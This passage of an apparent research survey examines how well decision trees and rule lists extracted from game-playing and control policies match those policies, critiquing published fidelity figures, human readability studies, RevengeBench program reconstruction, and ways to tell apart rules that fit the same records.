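McCarthy and colleagues don't report how often the agent turns, but these figures put limits on it. The rules correctly predict a turn in 16.3% of records. The table shows that between 58% and 99% of their predicted turns are right, so they predict a turn wrongly in at most 11.8% of records. At least 8.2% of records are therefore turns that the rules miss, and the agent turns in 25% to 36% of records overall. A surrogate that always goes forward would score between 64% and 76%. The rules add only about 4 to 16 percentage points to that, and miss between a third and just over half of the turns. (This assumes that the F1 score refers to turns and that all the figures come from the same records.)

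The rules for direction do better, with an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 83%. By the same calculation, always guessing the more common direction would score at most 61%. If the 84% also holds for the turns that the first set finds, the two sets together predict the correct action, out of three, about 77% of the time.

The researchers conclude from the accuracy that the agent follows consistent rules and that their method extracted them. The rule about lava is the best evidence for this, but we can learn little from it about these particular networks, because any agent with this success rate would rarely step into lava, however it chose its moves. The agent failed in 45 episodes (3%), and stepping into lava ends the episode, so it could have done this at most 45 times.

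The rule about walls is much weaker. In 42% of the records with a wall ahead, the agent drove into it. A few episodes could account for this, since the researchers report that the agent sometimes gets stuck until time runs out. Suppose it pushed against a wall for 100 steps in each of ten episodes, producing 1,000 exceptions, and in the other 1,490 episodes it turned away from a wall 1,380 times and never drove into one. The rule's agreement would be 58%, even though it described normal play perfectly and the exceptions all came from a separate fault. It is also possible that one of the three networks turns at walls and another often doesn't. Counting the exceptions by episode and by network would show which explanation is right.

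The small view also makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret. The networks' input shows where the goal is, but the rules' input shows it only when the goal is within the six squares. An accuracy of 80% is therefore compatible with a perfectly consistent policy, but it isn't evidence for one. The researchers also don't describe a separate test set, and they didn't use the rules to play the game.

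### Two attempts at the same Atari games

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, by Yiyu Qian and Liyuan Zhao, deals with larger games. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and RoadRunner has 18. Qian and Zhao trained networks for both with three algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, and recorded 1,000 episodes of each. An encoder compresses the screen images into 16 numbers, which serve as the features.

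The method selects a few of the recorded states for fitting:

1. For each state, calculate the Shapley value of every feature. This measures how much the feature pushes the network's output up or down, averaged over all the combinations of other features it could join.
2. Group the states into clusters with similar Shapley values, using as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find a state about equally far from both centres.
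4. Query the network for its action in that state.

Nine clusters form 36 pairs and 18 form 153, so each surrogate is fitted to only 36 or 153 records, despite the 1,000 episodes. These records are also borderline cases by design, so they may omit the most common situations.

Qian and Zhao then measured average fidelity over 100 episodes. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features, matched the PPO network for Ms. Pac-Man on 82.9% of choices but played noticeably worse. The RoadRunner tree that outplayed its DQN network comes from the same experiments and had a fidelity of 54.7%. Qian and Zhao give no baseline for either figure, and the baseline for Ms. Pac-Man may be high. In later records from a PPO network for this game, one leaf of the fitted tree covers 76,141 states, and the network chose the same action in 99.7% of them.

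Those later records come from Qian and colleagues, whose method, ReShap, revises the earlier one. ReShap fits the surrogate to every state the network visits and uses Shapley values only to comment on the result. The researchers also added LunarLander, whose features are physical quantities. This table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's:

| Game and algorithm | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
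|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | -1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | -258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | -598.8% |

Linear regression fails because it treats an action's number as a quantity. If similar observations are paired with action 2 in some cases and action 12 in others, it may predict action 7, which could be an unrelated move.

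With the full records, the RoadRunner tree for DQN no longer scores higher than its network. The earlier result may have depended on the 153 borderline states, although the networks may also differ between the papers. Fidelity and return can still diverge, as the DQN surrogates for LunarLander show. There, the tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states and the logistic regression on 73.0%, but the logistic regression's return was more than four times the tree's.

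The newer paper also casts doubt on the earlier A2C results. Qian and Zhao reported that a tree slightly outplayed the A2C network in RoadRunner, but Qian and colleagues' A2C network for that game chose the same action in all 278,159 recorded steps. Their A2C network for Ms. Pac-Man also never varied its action, yet the earlier A2C surrogate for that game chose among four. If both papers used the same network, those borderline states must have led it to choose actions that it never chooses in ordinary play.

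ReShap doesn't establish how closely a readable tree can match a policy. It reports fidelity only in bar charts, apart from the two LunarLander numbers, and doesn't give the size of the full trees. An unpruned tree can usually match nearly all of its own training records, so the 78.0% was presumably measured on other states, which the paper doesn't describe.

### A hundred leaves or several thousand

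Outside games, Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted a 100-leaf tree to a network that controls a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The tree matched the network's top action in 78.3% of test states.

The tree's largest leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action, a particular change at one substation. A surrogate that always gave this action would differ from the tree on at most 10.4% of the samples. If the test states are similar to the samples, this surrogate would therefore agree with the network on at least 67.9% of them, and possibly more often than the tree does. The other 99 leaves would then add at most about ten percentage points of agreement.

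Over 100 test episodes, the tree averaged a reward of 5,584 and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of them, while the network averaged 4,530 and did so in 37. An agent that did nothing averaged 1,821 and lasted the three weeks in three episodes. The researchers didn't test an agent that always takes the most common action, which would show how much of the tree's success depends on the leaves that choose other actions.

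They also fitted a random forest, a set of 100 larger trees that vote on the action. The forest has 190,628 nodes, compared with 199 for the single tree, yet it matched the network's top action in only 63.3% of test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect the training labels caused this. They sampled three actions for each state from the network's probabilities, so the same observation could appear with different labels, and the forest may have blurred them together. In play, the forest and the tree earned almost the same average reward, 5,581 and 5,584, despite the 15-point difference in how often they matched the network.

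The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* are much bigger. Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal worked with teams of five to seven simulated drones that look for targets on a 20-by-20 grid and send each other messages. Each drone's tree, fitted to 100,000 records from 1,000 episodes, has about 1,801 leaves at a depth of 15 and 4,201 at a depth of 20. The paper's main fidelity figure is 97.9%, plus or minus 1.2 points.

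Much of this fidelity comes from the features. Trees that used the 14 raw numbers a drone observes had a fidelity of only 78.2%. The researchers replaced these numbers with 50 features they designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range. Fidelity also depended on the type of message. Trees for these drones, which choose each message from a fixed set, had a fidelity 11.6 to 13.6 points higher than trees for two systems with continuous messages.

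A tree with 1,801 leaves has about 55 training records per leaf on average, and one with 4,201 leaves has about 24. On average, a leaf matches 94% of the held-out records that reach it. This is lower than the overall fidelity, probably because rarely used leaves match fewer of their records and count for little in the overall figure. The held-out records may come from the same episodes as the training records, which could inflate the fidelity.

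Farooq and Iqbal built these trees mainly for a program that calculates how likely the drones are to collide or get stuck. It calculated a 0.3% probability of collision, and its results for the safety properties were within 0.6 percentage points of simulations with the original networks. This is good evidence that the trees can be used to estimate how often something goes wrong. Nobody has to read the trees to make these estimates, and the close agreement doesn't show that a tree is right about any particular situation.

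### The results side by side

The agreement figures in this table aren't directly comparable, because the studies count different things as a match and test on different kinds of states.

| Policy | Fitted to | Surrogate and size | Agreement | Return relative to the policy | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid, three networks | 1,500 episodes | 2 conditions for turning, 4 for direction | 80% | Not tested | Counts only turning or going forward; no separate test set described |
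| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 36 borderline states | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably lower | No baseline |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 153 borderline states | Tree | 54.7% | Slightly higher | No baseline |
| LunarLander, DQN | All visited states | Full tree, size not given | 78.0% | 45.6% | Test states not described |
| LunarLander, DQN | All visited states | Logistic regression, 36 numbers | 73.0% | 198.4% | Test states not described |
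| Power grid | States with a line above 85% of its limit | Tree, 100 leaves | 78.3% | 123% | One action everywhere would get at least about 68% |
| Power grid | Same states | Forest, about 95,000 leaves | 63.3% | 123% | Training labels sampled, agreement measured on top actions |
| Drone teams | 100,000 records per drone | Tree, about 1,801 or 4,201 leaves | 97.9% | Safety results within 0.6 points | Test records may share episodes with the training records |

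The power-grid tree is small but mostly repeats one action, and the drone trees match their networks closely but are far too long to read. Garrido-Merchán's list for pole balancing has only nine clauses and matched the network's action in about 90% of states, but it earned less than half of the network's return. None of these results shows a surrogate that is short, matches its policy clearly better than a constant action would, and earns a similar return. The published figures don't rule out such a surrogate, because the most promising trees, for Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, were reported without their sizes.

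### Can a person read the result?

Qian and Zhao tested this with 30 people who had training in reinforcement learning. Each participant received the tree for the PPO network in Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree gives in each state. The researchers recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues describe the same design with 50 people.

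The results are hard to assess. The main text of the earlier paper gives no accuracy, time or trust figures, although its abstract claims a substantial improvement in human understanding. The ReShap paper shows its results only as charts. Neither study describes a control group that predicted actions without the tree. Both papers set out a plan to compare trust in clips of the network's and the tree's play, but they describe trust ratings only for the tree. Four states are too few to show whether people can follow the rest of the tree, even with more participants.

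The second question in the ReShap study shows what participants had to do. It gives feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. The tree in the earlier paper leads to an answer in three steps:

```
Feature 12 at most 14,173.283?  yes
Feature 4 at most 2,304.729?    yes
Feature 2 at most 6,694.608?    yes  ->  action 7
```

Anyone who can compare numbers can answer this correctly without knowing that the game contains ghosts.

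The question also doesn't fit ReShap's tree. Qian and colleagues write that they based the questions on that tree, but the path they trace through it uses features 13, 7 and 11, with cutoffs of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. All four questions use features 2, 4 and 12, with values mostly in the thousands, as in the earlier tree. The participants therefore seem to have read the earlier tree, and if so, their answers are not evidence about ReShap's.

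Even perfect answers would show only that people can follow the tree, because predicting the network also depends on the tree's fidelity. Someone who followed the LunarLander tree without mistakes would predict the DQN's action 78% of the time. If they misread one state in ten, they would be right about 70% of the time, or more if some misreadings happened to give the DQN's action.

Understanding a tree also depends on knowing what its features mean. One path through the LunarLander tree for PPO fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its rotation is at most 0.02. A reader can picture this situation and may wonder why the rotation matters. The matching path for Ms. Pac-Man gives action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. This path is also short, but a reader can't tell what was on the screen. Qian and colleagues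 list this loss of meaning as a limitation.

They also had a language model explain the path in words. It repeated the three comparisons, then added that the agent identifies the state as a "high-certainty scenario" because 99.7% of the records in the leaf have the same action. That figure measures how uniform the records are, and the network could have been nearly undecided in every one of them. The explanation is easier to read than the tree, but the tree doesn't support its description of the agent as certain.

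The power-grid tree has meaningful features, but someone who had studied the whole tree would probably still be wrong about what the network responds to. The tree's first test is which of a substation's connection points, called buses, a certain piece of equipment is connected to, and most of the tests near the top are similar. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much the network and the tree each depend on their inputs by scrambling one input at a time. The tree depended mostly on how the equipment was connected, while the network depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded. The researchers caution that this method can mislead when inputs are correlated, as they may well be in a power grid.

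Kohler and colleagues measure readability without human subjects, using program length and running time per decision. Counting leaves and questions roughly indicates how such measures would rank these trees. The drone tree with 1,801 leaves is about 18 times as long as the power-grid tree. But a decision takes at most 15 questions in the drone tree and up to 18 in the power-grid tree, so the longer tree can be quicker to follow. A reader who wants to check one decision might therefore choose a different tree from a reader who wants to know the whole policy.

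These measures are easy to compute and repeatable, so researchers can apply them to thousands of surrogates. They don't show whether the terms mean anything to a person, since "feature 13" takes up about as much space as "ghost distance". The result also depends on where the program starts. The Ms. Pac-Man tree looks short if its 16 features are treated as the inputs, but the full calculation begins with 28,224 pixel values and includes the encoder that compresses them.

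A human study could measure understanding more directly by asking participants to predict the network's action instead of the tree's. One group would study the tree and another would watch recordings of the network's play, and both would then predict the network's actions in new states without looking back at the material. Some of these states should be ones where the tree is wrong, to test whether it makes people confident in a false prediction. The network should also take its rarer actions in enough of the states that always naming the most common action doesn't give a high score.

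## Telling apart rules that fit the same records

A rule can predict every recorded action and still be the wrong description of a policy, because a different rule may predict the same actions. Suppose that in the ghost-and-coin game the coin always appears in the agent's row, somewhere to its right. We take 1,000 records in which the coin is on the board, the agent is still in that row, and the ghost is more than two squares away. The policy moved right in all of them, so two rules fit perfectly:

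```
RULE A   Step towards the coin.
RULE B   Step right.
```

Both rules have 100% fidelity, including on held-back episodes. Balanced accuracy and kappa can't separate them either, since these measures depend only on the predicted actions. More records from the same game wouldn't help, because the game never produces a position where the rules differ. The rule a researcher gets depends on the fitting procedure, which will produce rule B if the action labels are up, right, down and left, and rule A if they include "towards the coin" but not "right".

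The experimenter can tell the two rules apart by moving the coin. With the agent in the centre of the board and the ghost in a corner, nine squares lie directly to the left of the agent, above it or below it. For a coin on any of these, rule A gives a move towards the coin and rule B gives a move right. Rule B is wrong if the policy moves towards the coin in all nine positions, and rule A is wrong if it always moves right. If the policy does something else, such as following the coin to the left but ignoring it above or below, neither rule describes the policy outside the original records.

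Only the coin should move in this test. If the experimenter mirrored the whole board, the ghost would change sides too, and a change in the policy's move could be a response to either. This matters if the ghost's position was also constant in the log. Suppose that in all 1,000 records the ghost was in the agent's row, at least three squares to its left. A third rule, "step away from the ghost", then fits perfectly as well. The table shows what each rule gives when the agent is in the centre:

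| Coin | Ghost | Towards the coin | Right | Away from the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 squares right | 3 squares left | right | right | right |
| 3 squares above | 3 squares left | up | right | right |
| 3 squares right | 3 squares below | right | right | up |
| 3 squares above | 3 squares right | up | right | left |

The first position is like those in the log. The second and third each change one thing, and together they separate the three rules. The fourth separates them in a single query, because each rule gives a different move. But if the policy moves down in the fourth position, all three rules are wrong, and the experimenter needs the second and third positions to find out whether the coin or the ghost changed the policy's move.

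### Correlated features in published policies

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a program learns to drive by imitating a person whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever they brake. A program that sees the dashboard can predict most of the braking from the light. When it drives by itself, it fails to brake because the light is off, and the light stays off until it brakes. A program that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to use the road. To fix the problem, the researchers train a policy that can work with many different selections of features, then find the right selection by consulting the expert or letting the policy act.

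A surrogate is also an imitator, so it can make the same mistake about the policy it describes. This makes the previous action a risky feature. If a policy keeps each action for five steps, the rule "repeat the last action" matches 80% of its choices but doesn't show what determines them. Some policies do depend on the previous action, such as the handwritten pole-balancing policy that reverses its last push, so the feature can't simply be left out.

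In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated. If this means a correlation coefficient of 0.999, and both heights have the same average and spread, the typical gap between them is √(2 × 0.001), or about 4.5% of a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 45 pixels, the gap would be about two pixels. A rule that tests one height will then sort nearly all records the same way as a rule that tests the other.

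Quentin Delfosse and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents trained on Pong can rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They changed the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which breaks the correlation between the paddle and the ball, and many policies performed poorly. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) describe this finding in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* and found the same problem in a program they had extracted from a Pong network. One of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle. When they replaced it with the height of the ball, the program played about equally well in ordinary Pong and no longer did worse in the changed game.

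The edit shows what the program depended on, but not what the network depended on, because CART could have split on the opponent's paddle height even if the network used only the ball. The method makes this substitution more likely because it also lets the tree split on the difference between any two features, and "ball height minus own height" is nearly identical to "opponent's height minus own height". Running the network itself in the changed game would test its dependence directly. Even a careful reader of the tree could miss a dependence on the opponent's paddle if the features leave it out, as those listed for VIPER's Pong tree do.

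The same paper contains a case where the true rule is known. Kohler and colleagues fitted a program to a human expert's fertiliser schedule for simulated maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program reproduced the schedule with 100% accuracy. But besides the days since planting, it tests the plants' growth stage, biomass and grain weight, each subtracted from a figure for nitrogen. The schedule, as the paper describes it, uses none of those three. Plants grow over time, so their size can presumably stand in for the number of days since planting. The researchers offer the program as an interpretation of the expert's method, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that the expert considers grain weight. Stunting the simulated crop could distinguish the program from the schedule, because the program's doses might change while the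 schedule would stay the same.

### Equal-fidelity sets

Rather than choosing one rule from several that fit, a researcher can try to find them all. The equal-fidelity set contains every surrogate of a given kind whose fidelity is close to the best:

```
fidelity of the surrogate ≥ best fidelity - ε
```

The researcher chooses the tolerance ε, for example half a percentage point. The set is usually called a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing.

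A computer can score every candidate tree when the trees are small. With ten yes-or-no features, a full tree of depth 2 has one question at the top and one on each side, so there are 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 possible trees. There are about 3.3 million at depth 3 and about 19 trillion at depth 4, so scoring every tree soon becomes impossible.

A feature that every tree in the set uses is better supported than one that only half of them use, at least among trees of that kind built from those features. The positions to test on the policy are those where the trees give different actions, as in the table above. Testing positions where they all agree can show that the whole set is wrong, but it can't narrow the choice between them.

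If the set is too large to list, refitting gives a rough picture of it. The researcher draws whole episodes at random from the log, with replacement, until the sample has as many episodes as the log, so some episodes can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then fits a new tree to the sample, repeats both steps a few hundred times, and counts how often each question appears in the trees.

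Suppose the coin was on the agent's left in ten of the 1,000 records, each from a different episode, and the policy moved towards the coin in six of them and right in the other four. Rule A then matches 996 records and rule B matches 994. Rule B would score higher in about 21% of refits, because the resampled log would contain more copies of the four records than of the six, and the two rules would tie in another 11%. Refitting would therefore show that the preference for rule A depends on very few records.

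Refitting can't show that the choice between two rules was arbitrary when no record separates them. If the coin was on the right in all 1,000 records, rules A and B tie in every resampled log. A program that always breaks ties the same way would then print the same rule every time, and the result would look stable. A question that changes between refits is evidence against reading much into it, but one that stays the same may only reflect how the procedure chooses among rules.

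### How much extracted trees vary

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, measured how much trees extracted from the same model differ. Their method reduces one source of variation, the shortage of records deep in the tree. It estimates the distribution of inputs, then generates n new inputs at each node that satisfy all the conditions on the path to it. It labels these inputs with the original model and uses the labels to choose the next condition. An older method, born-again trees, generates inputs without regard to the path and discards those that don't reach the node, so few are left at deeper levels.

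The model was a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. The researchers extracted ten trees with each method and compared every pair. Two nodes in the same place counted as equal only if they tested the same feature with the same cutoff:

| New inputs per node | Path-based sampling | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% of nodes equal | 22% |
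| 20,000 | 67% | 25% |

Even with the better method and ten times as many inputs, a third of the nodes differed between two trees describing the same model. The measure is strict, because a small shift in a cutoff counts as a difference, and a different question near the top can change every node below it. Two trees could therefore share few nodes and still give nearly the same predictions. But someone who wants to read the questions needs them to be stable, and many of them weren't. The result comes from a medical model, and trees for a game with four or five features might vary less.

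Bastani and colleagues prove that, as n grows, their trees' predictions approach those of the tree the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes that one question is strictly best at every node, which they expect to hold in practice. The assumption fails in the example with the coin always on the right, because two questions about perfectly correlated features are equally good however many inputs the procedure generates. Even where the assumption holds, the limit is the best greedy tree for the chosen distribution of inputs, and that tree may not use the features the model uses. The researchers state that a tree which approximates a model well mirrors its computation, but the fertiliser program matched its target perfectly without mirroring its computation.

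### Comparing the rules of two agents

This variation makes it difficult to compare policies through their rules. In *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024) compared policies this way in Wumpus World, a toy problem in which an agent searches a cave for gold and has to carry it back to the entrance. The agent feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to a monster, the Wumpus. The researchers trained three networks, one of which also received maps of its earlier observations, and compared them with an agent they wrote in formal logic. The logic agent keeps a record of the cave and works out which squares are safe.

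They fitted a tree to each agent's play and treated every path from the top to a leaf as a rule. To compare two rules, they used the Jaccard similarity of their conditions:

```
J = number of conditions in both rules / number of conditions in either rule
```

Two rules matched if J was at least 0.6. For example, the logic agent's tree has a rule to turn if there is no bump, no breeze and no gold in hand and the agent is at the entrance. The second network's tree has a rule with the same conditions except "no bump", so the rules share three of the four conditions and J is 3/4. These rules match under the paper's definition, even though the second rule's action is to move forward. However, the five matches the paper reports for this network are consistent with the printed rules only if pairs with different actions don't count.

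| Agent | Games won | Rules | Rules matching the logic agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 31.5% | 12 | 4 |
| Second network, new rewards | 38.0% | 12 | 5 |
| Third network, with maps | 45.2% | 13 | 7 |
| Logic agent | 50.8% | 9 | - |

Pawlicki and colleagues conclude that the networks and the logic agent use largely different rules, and that a closer match goes with better play. To support the first claim, the study would need to know how many rules match when both trees describe the same agent. It doesn't report such a comparison, but a small example shows that the number can be low. These two trees for the ghost-and-coin game give the same action in every position:

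```
TREE 1                                  TREE 2

Ghost near, coin adjacent: coin         Coin adjacent: coin
Ghost near, coin not adjacent: away     Coin not adjacent, ghost near: away
Ghost not near: coin                    Coin not adjacent, ghost not near: coin
```

The middle rules have identical conditions. Each of the other pairs that give the same action shares at most one of two conditions, so J is at most 0.5. Only one rule in three matches, although the trees describe the same behaviour. The first network's four matches out of 12 are the same proportion, which could result from a real difference in behaviour or from CART making its splits in a different order.

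The logic agent is a fixed program, but its tree had nine rules in the main comparison and seven in a later one that seems to use the same 4-by-4 grid. This is indirect evidence that refits differed in this study. The researchers could measure the variation by fitting, for example, 20 trees to separate batches of the logic agent's games and counting the rules that match between them. Four matches for a network would indicate a difference if those trees typically matched on eight rules of nine, but not if they typically matched on four or five.

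The second claim, that a closer match goes with better play, is based on three networks, and two random rankings of three items agree one time in six. The study's results on bigger grids are evidence against this claim, because the two sets of rules became more alike as the agents' win rates moved apart. As the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 7 by 7, matches for the network with maps rose from 7 of its 15 rules to 16 of 17. Its share of games won fell from 44% to 15%, while the logic agent's rose from 50% to 64%.

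The trees were also only about 70% accurate, partly because they received the agent's current observations but not the logic agent's record of the cave. The first line of that agent's 12-line program has it climb out if it is at the entrance with the gold, whereas the first test in the fitted tree is whether the agent has bumped into a wall. Several later lines of the program depend on which squares the agent knows to be safe, so no tree without that information could recover them. Pawlicki and colleagues call the extracted rules a partial and potentially biased snapshot, and recommend measuring their fidelity systematically.

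### Reconstructing programs whose code is known

Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, built a larger test with known targets. They asked each of twelve language models to reconstruct 75 game-playing programs from their play, without showing them the code. Because the targets are written programs rather than trained networks, the researchers know exactly how each one chooses its actions. Other language models had written the programs for tournaments in BattleSnake, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. The researchers picked the 15 strongest from a pool of 40 in each game, which excluded trivial programs such as a poker player that always folds. The targets are 29 to 443 lines long.

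An investigation has five rounds, in each of which the model:

1. receives recordings of the target playing against 20 opponents, with a list of the states where its current reconstruction chose a different action;
2. may write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, and watch the target play them;
3. revises its reconstruction, with at most 30 steps per round for reading, testing and editing.

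The score is the average distance between the two programs' actions in states that the target visits in new games. A distance of 0 means identical actions and 1 means completely different ones. In BattleSnake, any wrong direction counts as 1. In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 gives a small distance, while folding instead of betting gives 1. Each model begins with a simple starter program, and the main result is how much of the starter's distance it removes:

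```
share closed = 1 - (lowest distance in any round / starter's distance)
```

On average, the models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) of the initial distance. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with a different coding tool and a setting that let it reason for longer. These figures use each model's best round. For 16% to 55% of the targets, depending on the model, the last reconstruction was worse than an earlier one.

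A model can reach a low distance without recovering the target's code. Rahmani and colleagues point out that different programs can behave almost identically in a limited number of games, so a reconstruction may be one of many that fit. As a baseline for RoboCode, where a program controls a tank, they drew five other programs at random from the pool and kept the one closest to the target. Its average distance was 0.10, compared with 0.08 for GPT-5's reconstructions and between 0.16 and 0.19 for those of the three other models in the comparison. Programs written independently of a target could therefore match its actions better than most attempts to reconstruct it.

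The researchers' main score compares only actions, although they had the real code and could have checked whether the reconstructions have the right structure. To test whether the recovered code is useful, they also asked five language models to write programs that beat a target, giving them either no information about the target, its recovered code or its real code. All five won more often with the recovered code than with no information, and most often with the real code. This supports using reconstructions to predict an opponent, at least for the 20 targets tested, which were the ones the researchers had recovered best. The advantage of the real code shows that the reconstructions missed something that mattered in play.

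### How much the probes helped

A probe is a restricted intervention. In the ghost-and-coin game, the experimenter can put the coin on any free square, but in RevengeBench, a model can influence the target's situation only by playing against it. In one BattleSnake investigation, GPT-5's hypothesis was that the target avoided unsafe moves and headed for the nearest food. To find out whether the target favored vertical or horizontal moves, GPT-5 looked for states where both would bring the target equally close to the food. It also wrote a cautious opponent that avoids walls, so that games would last longer and reach more varied states. Weaker models often used an opponent that did nothing.

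Four models did the task both with and without probes. The table gives their mean distances over the five games:

| Model | With probes | Without probes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Rahmani and colleagues report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game. In their table of rounded averages, the distance was higher with probes in five combinations, so the number should be at most 15. In three more, the distances with and without probes are equal after rounding.

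The average improvement was 0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.046 across the 20 combinations. Treating the combinations as independent gives a 95% interval of about -0.01 to 0.03, so the true average benefit could be zero. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved in all five games, but the models mostly had one run per target, and repeated runs with Gemma 4 31B gave quite different results in three of the games.

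This only weakly supports probing as these models did it, but it doesn't show that interventions are useless. The 20 opponents in each round already put the target in many different situations, unlike a log in which the coin is always on the right. The score also counts only states that the target reaches in ordinary play, so a probe that reveals what a program does in a rare situation would hardly improve the score, even if it ruled out a wrong explanation of the program. In the ghost-and-coin example, moving the coin would show which rule was wrong without raising either rule's fidelity on the original game.

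### A formal account of the problem

In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

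The paper treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers questions about a system. A task consists of three choices: a set of queries with a weight for each, a set of allowed surrogates, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. Each surrogate e then has an average error:

```
L(e) = weighted average over queries q of D(system's answer to q, e's answer to q)
```

The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed surrogate has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher declared unimportant in advance. If several share the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

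In the ghost-and-coin example, a query is "which move does the policy make in this position?", the allowed surrogates are rules A and B, and D is 0 if a rule gives the policy's move and 1 if it doesn't. If all the positions come from the original game, L is 0 for both rules and the task isn't identifiable. If 10% of the weight instead goes to positions with the coin on the left, and the policy heads for the coin there, L(A) is still 0 but L(B) is 0.1, so rule A is the only answer. As long as some surrogate answers every query correctly, adding queries can remove surrogates from the set of perfect ones but can't add any.

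Another way to get a single answer is to allow fewer surrogates, for example by excluding rules that mention a fixed direction. According to the paper, such restrictions are acceptable if researchers state them, because readers can then treat them as assumptions instead of findings. A preference for simple explanations is another such restriction, but it may not leave a single answer. In the paper's worked example, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, into two parts, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. An explanation that mentions only the first part predicts every output, and so does one that mentions only the second. Both are equally simple, and both are incomplete. Setting the first part to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the second explanation fails to predict. Setting the second part to 1 instead rules out the first explanation, leaving only the one that mentions both parts.

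### Fitting rules to an untrained network

The paper also proposes a control that would have exposed the salmon result. Researchers apply the same analysis to copies of the network with random weights, then check whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. With B random copies and a score T, such as accuracy, the p-value is:

```
p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)
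```

With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are just enough to reach 0.048. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive from the internal activity of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Much of the information was apparently already in the words of the review and remained after passing through random layers.

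*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests language models, but its control could also work for rules fitted to a game policy. An experimenter would create 20 untrained networks with the same structure as the policy and record each network's action in the same recorded states. Using the same states matters because an untrained network playing on its own might spend whole episodes walking into a wall. The experimenter would then fit a tree of the same size to each set of actions and test all the trees on the same held-back episodes.

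Kappa is a better score for this comparison than plain fidelity, because an untrained network may give the same action in almost every state. Kappa is undefined for a network that always gives the same action, so such networks need separate treatment. Suppose the trained policy's tree has a kappa of 0.59, and three of the 20 untrained networks have trees with at least that. Then p = 4/21, or about 0.19. The tree would still predict the policy as well as before, but its close fit with only a few readable questions would no longer suggest that training had produced an orderly policy, because networks with random weights can also have simple boundaries between their actions.

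The score should measure what the researcher is claiming. A researcher who infers from the first question in a tree that the policy gives special weight to the ghost should count how often trees for untrained networks also begin with the ghost. If eight of 20 do, the question may be at the top mostly because of the features and the recorded states. Trees for partly trained versions of the policy can also show whether the question moved to the top as the agent learned to avoid the ghost.

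More than one rule can pass this control. A network that has learned to collect coins on the right might behave very differently from every untrained copy, but "step towards the coin" and "step right" would fit its records equally well until someone moved the coin.

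## What matching behaviour leaves unknown about mechanism, goals and new situations

A rule such as "step towards the coin" in a fitted list can predict every held-back record even if the policy acts differently in similar situations that the log doesn't cover, isn't trying to get the coin, or doesn't work out where the coin is and head there. Someone who reads the rule usually concludes more than the records show, and may take any of these possibilities to be ruled out.

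### From a rule to a general habit

Suppose a list for the ghost-and-coin game contains the rule "ghost directly to the right: don't step right". This rule doesn't show that the policy also avoids stepping up, down or left into a ghost, even though the game works the same way in every direction and a policy that scores well has presumably learned to avoid ghosts. A network with a separate input for each square isn't built to treat the four directions as equivalent. It has to learn each one from experience, and its training may have included few ghosts from below.

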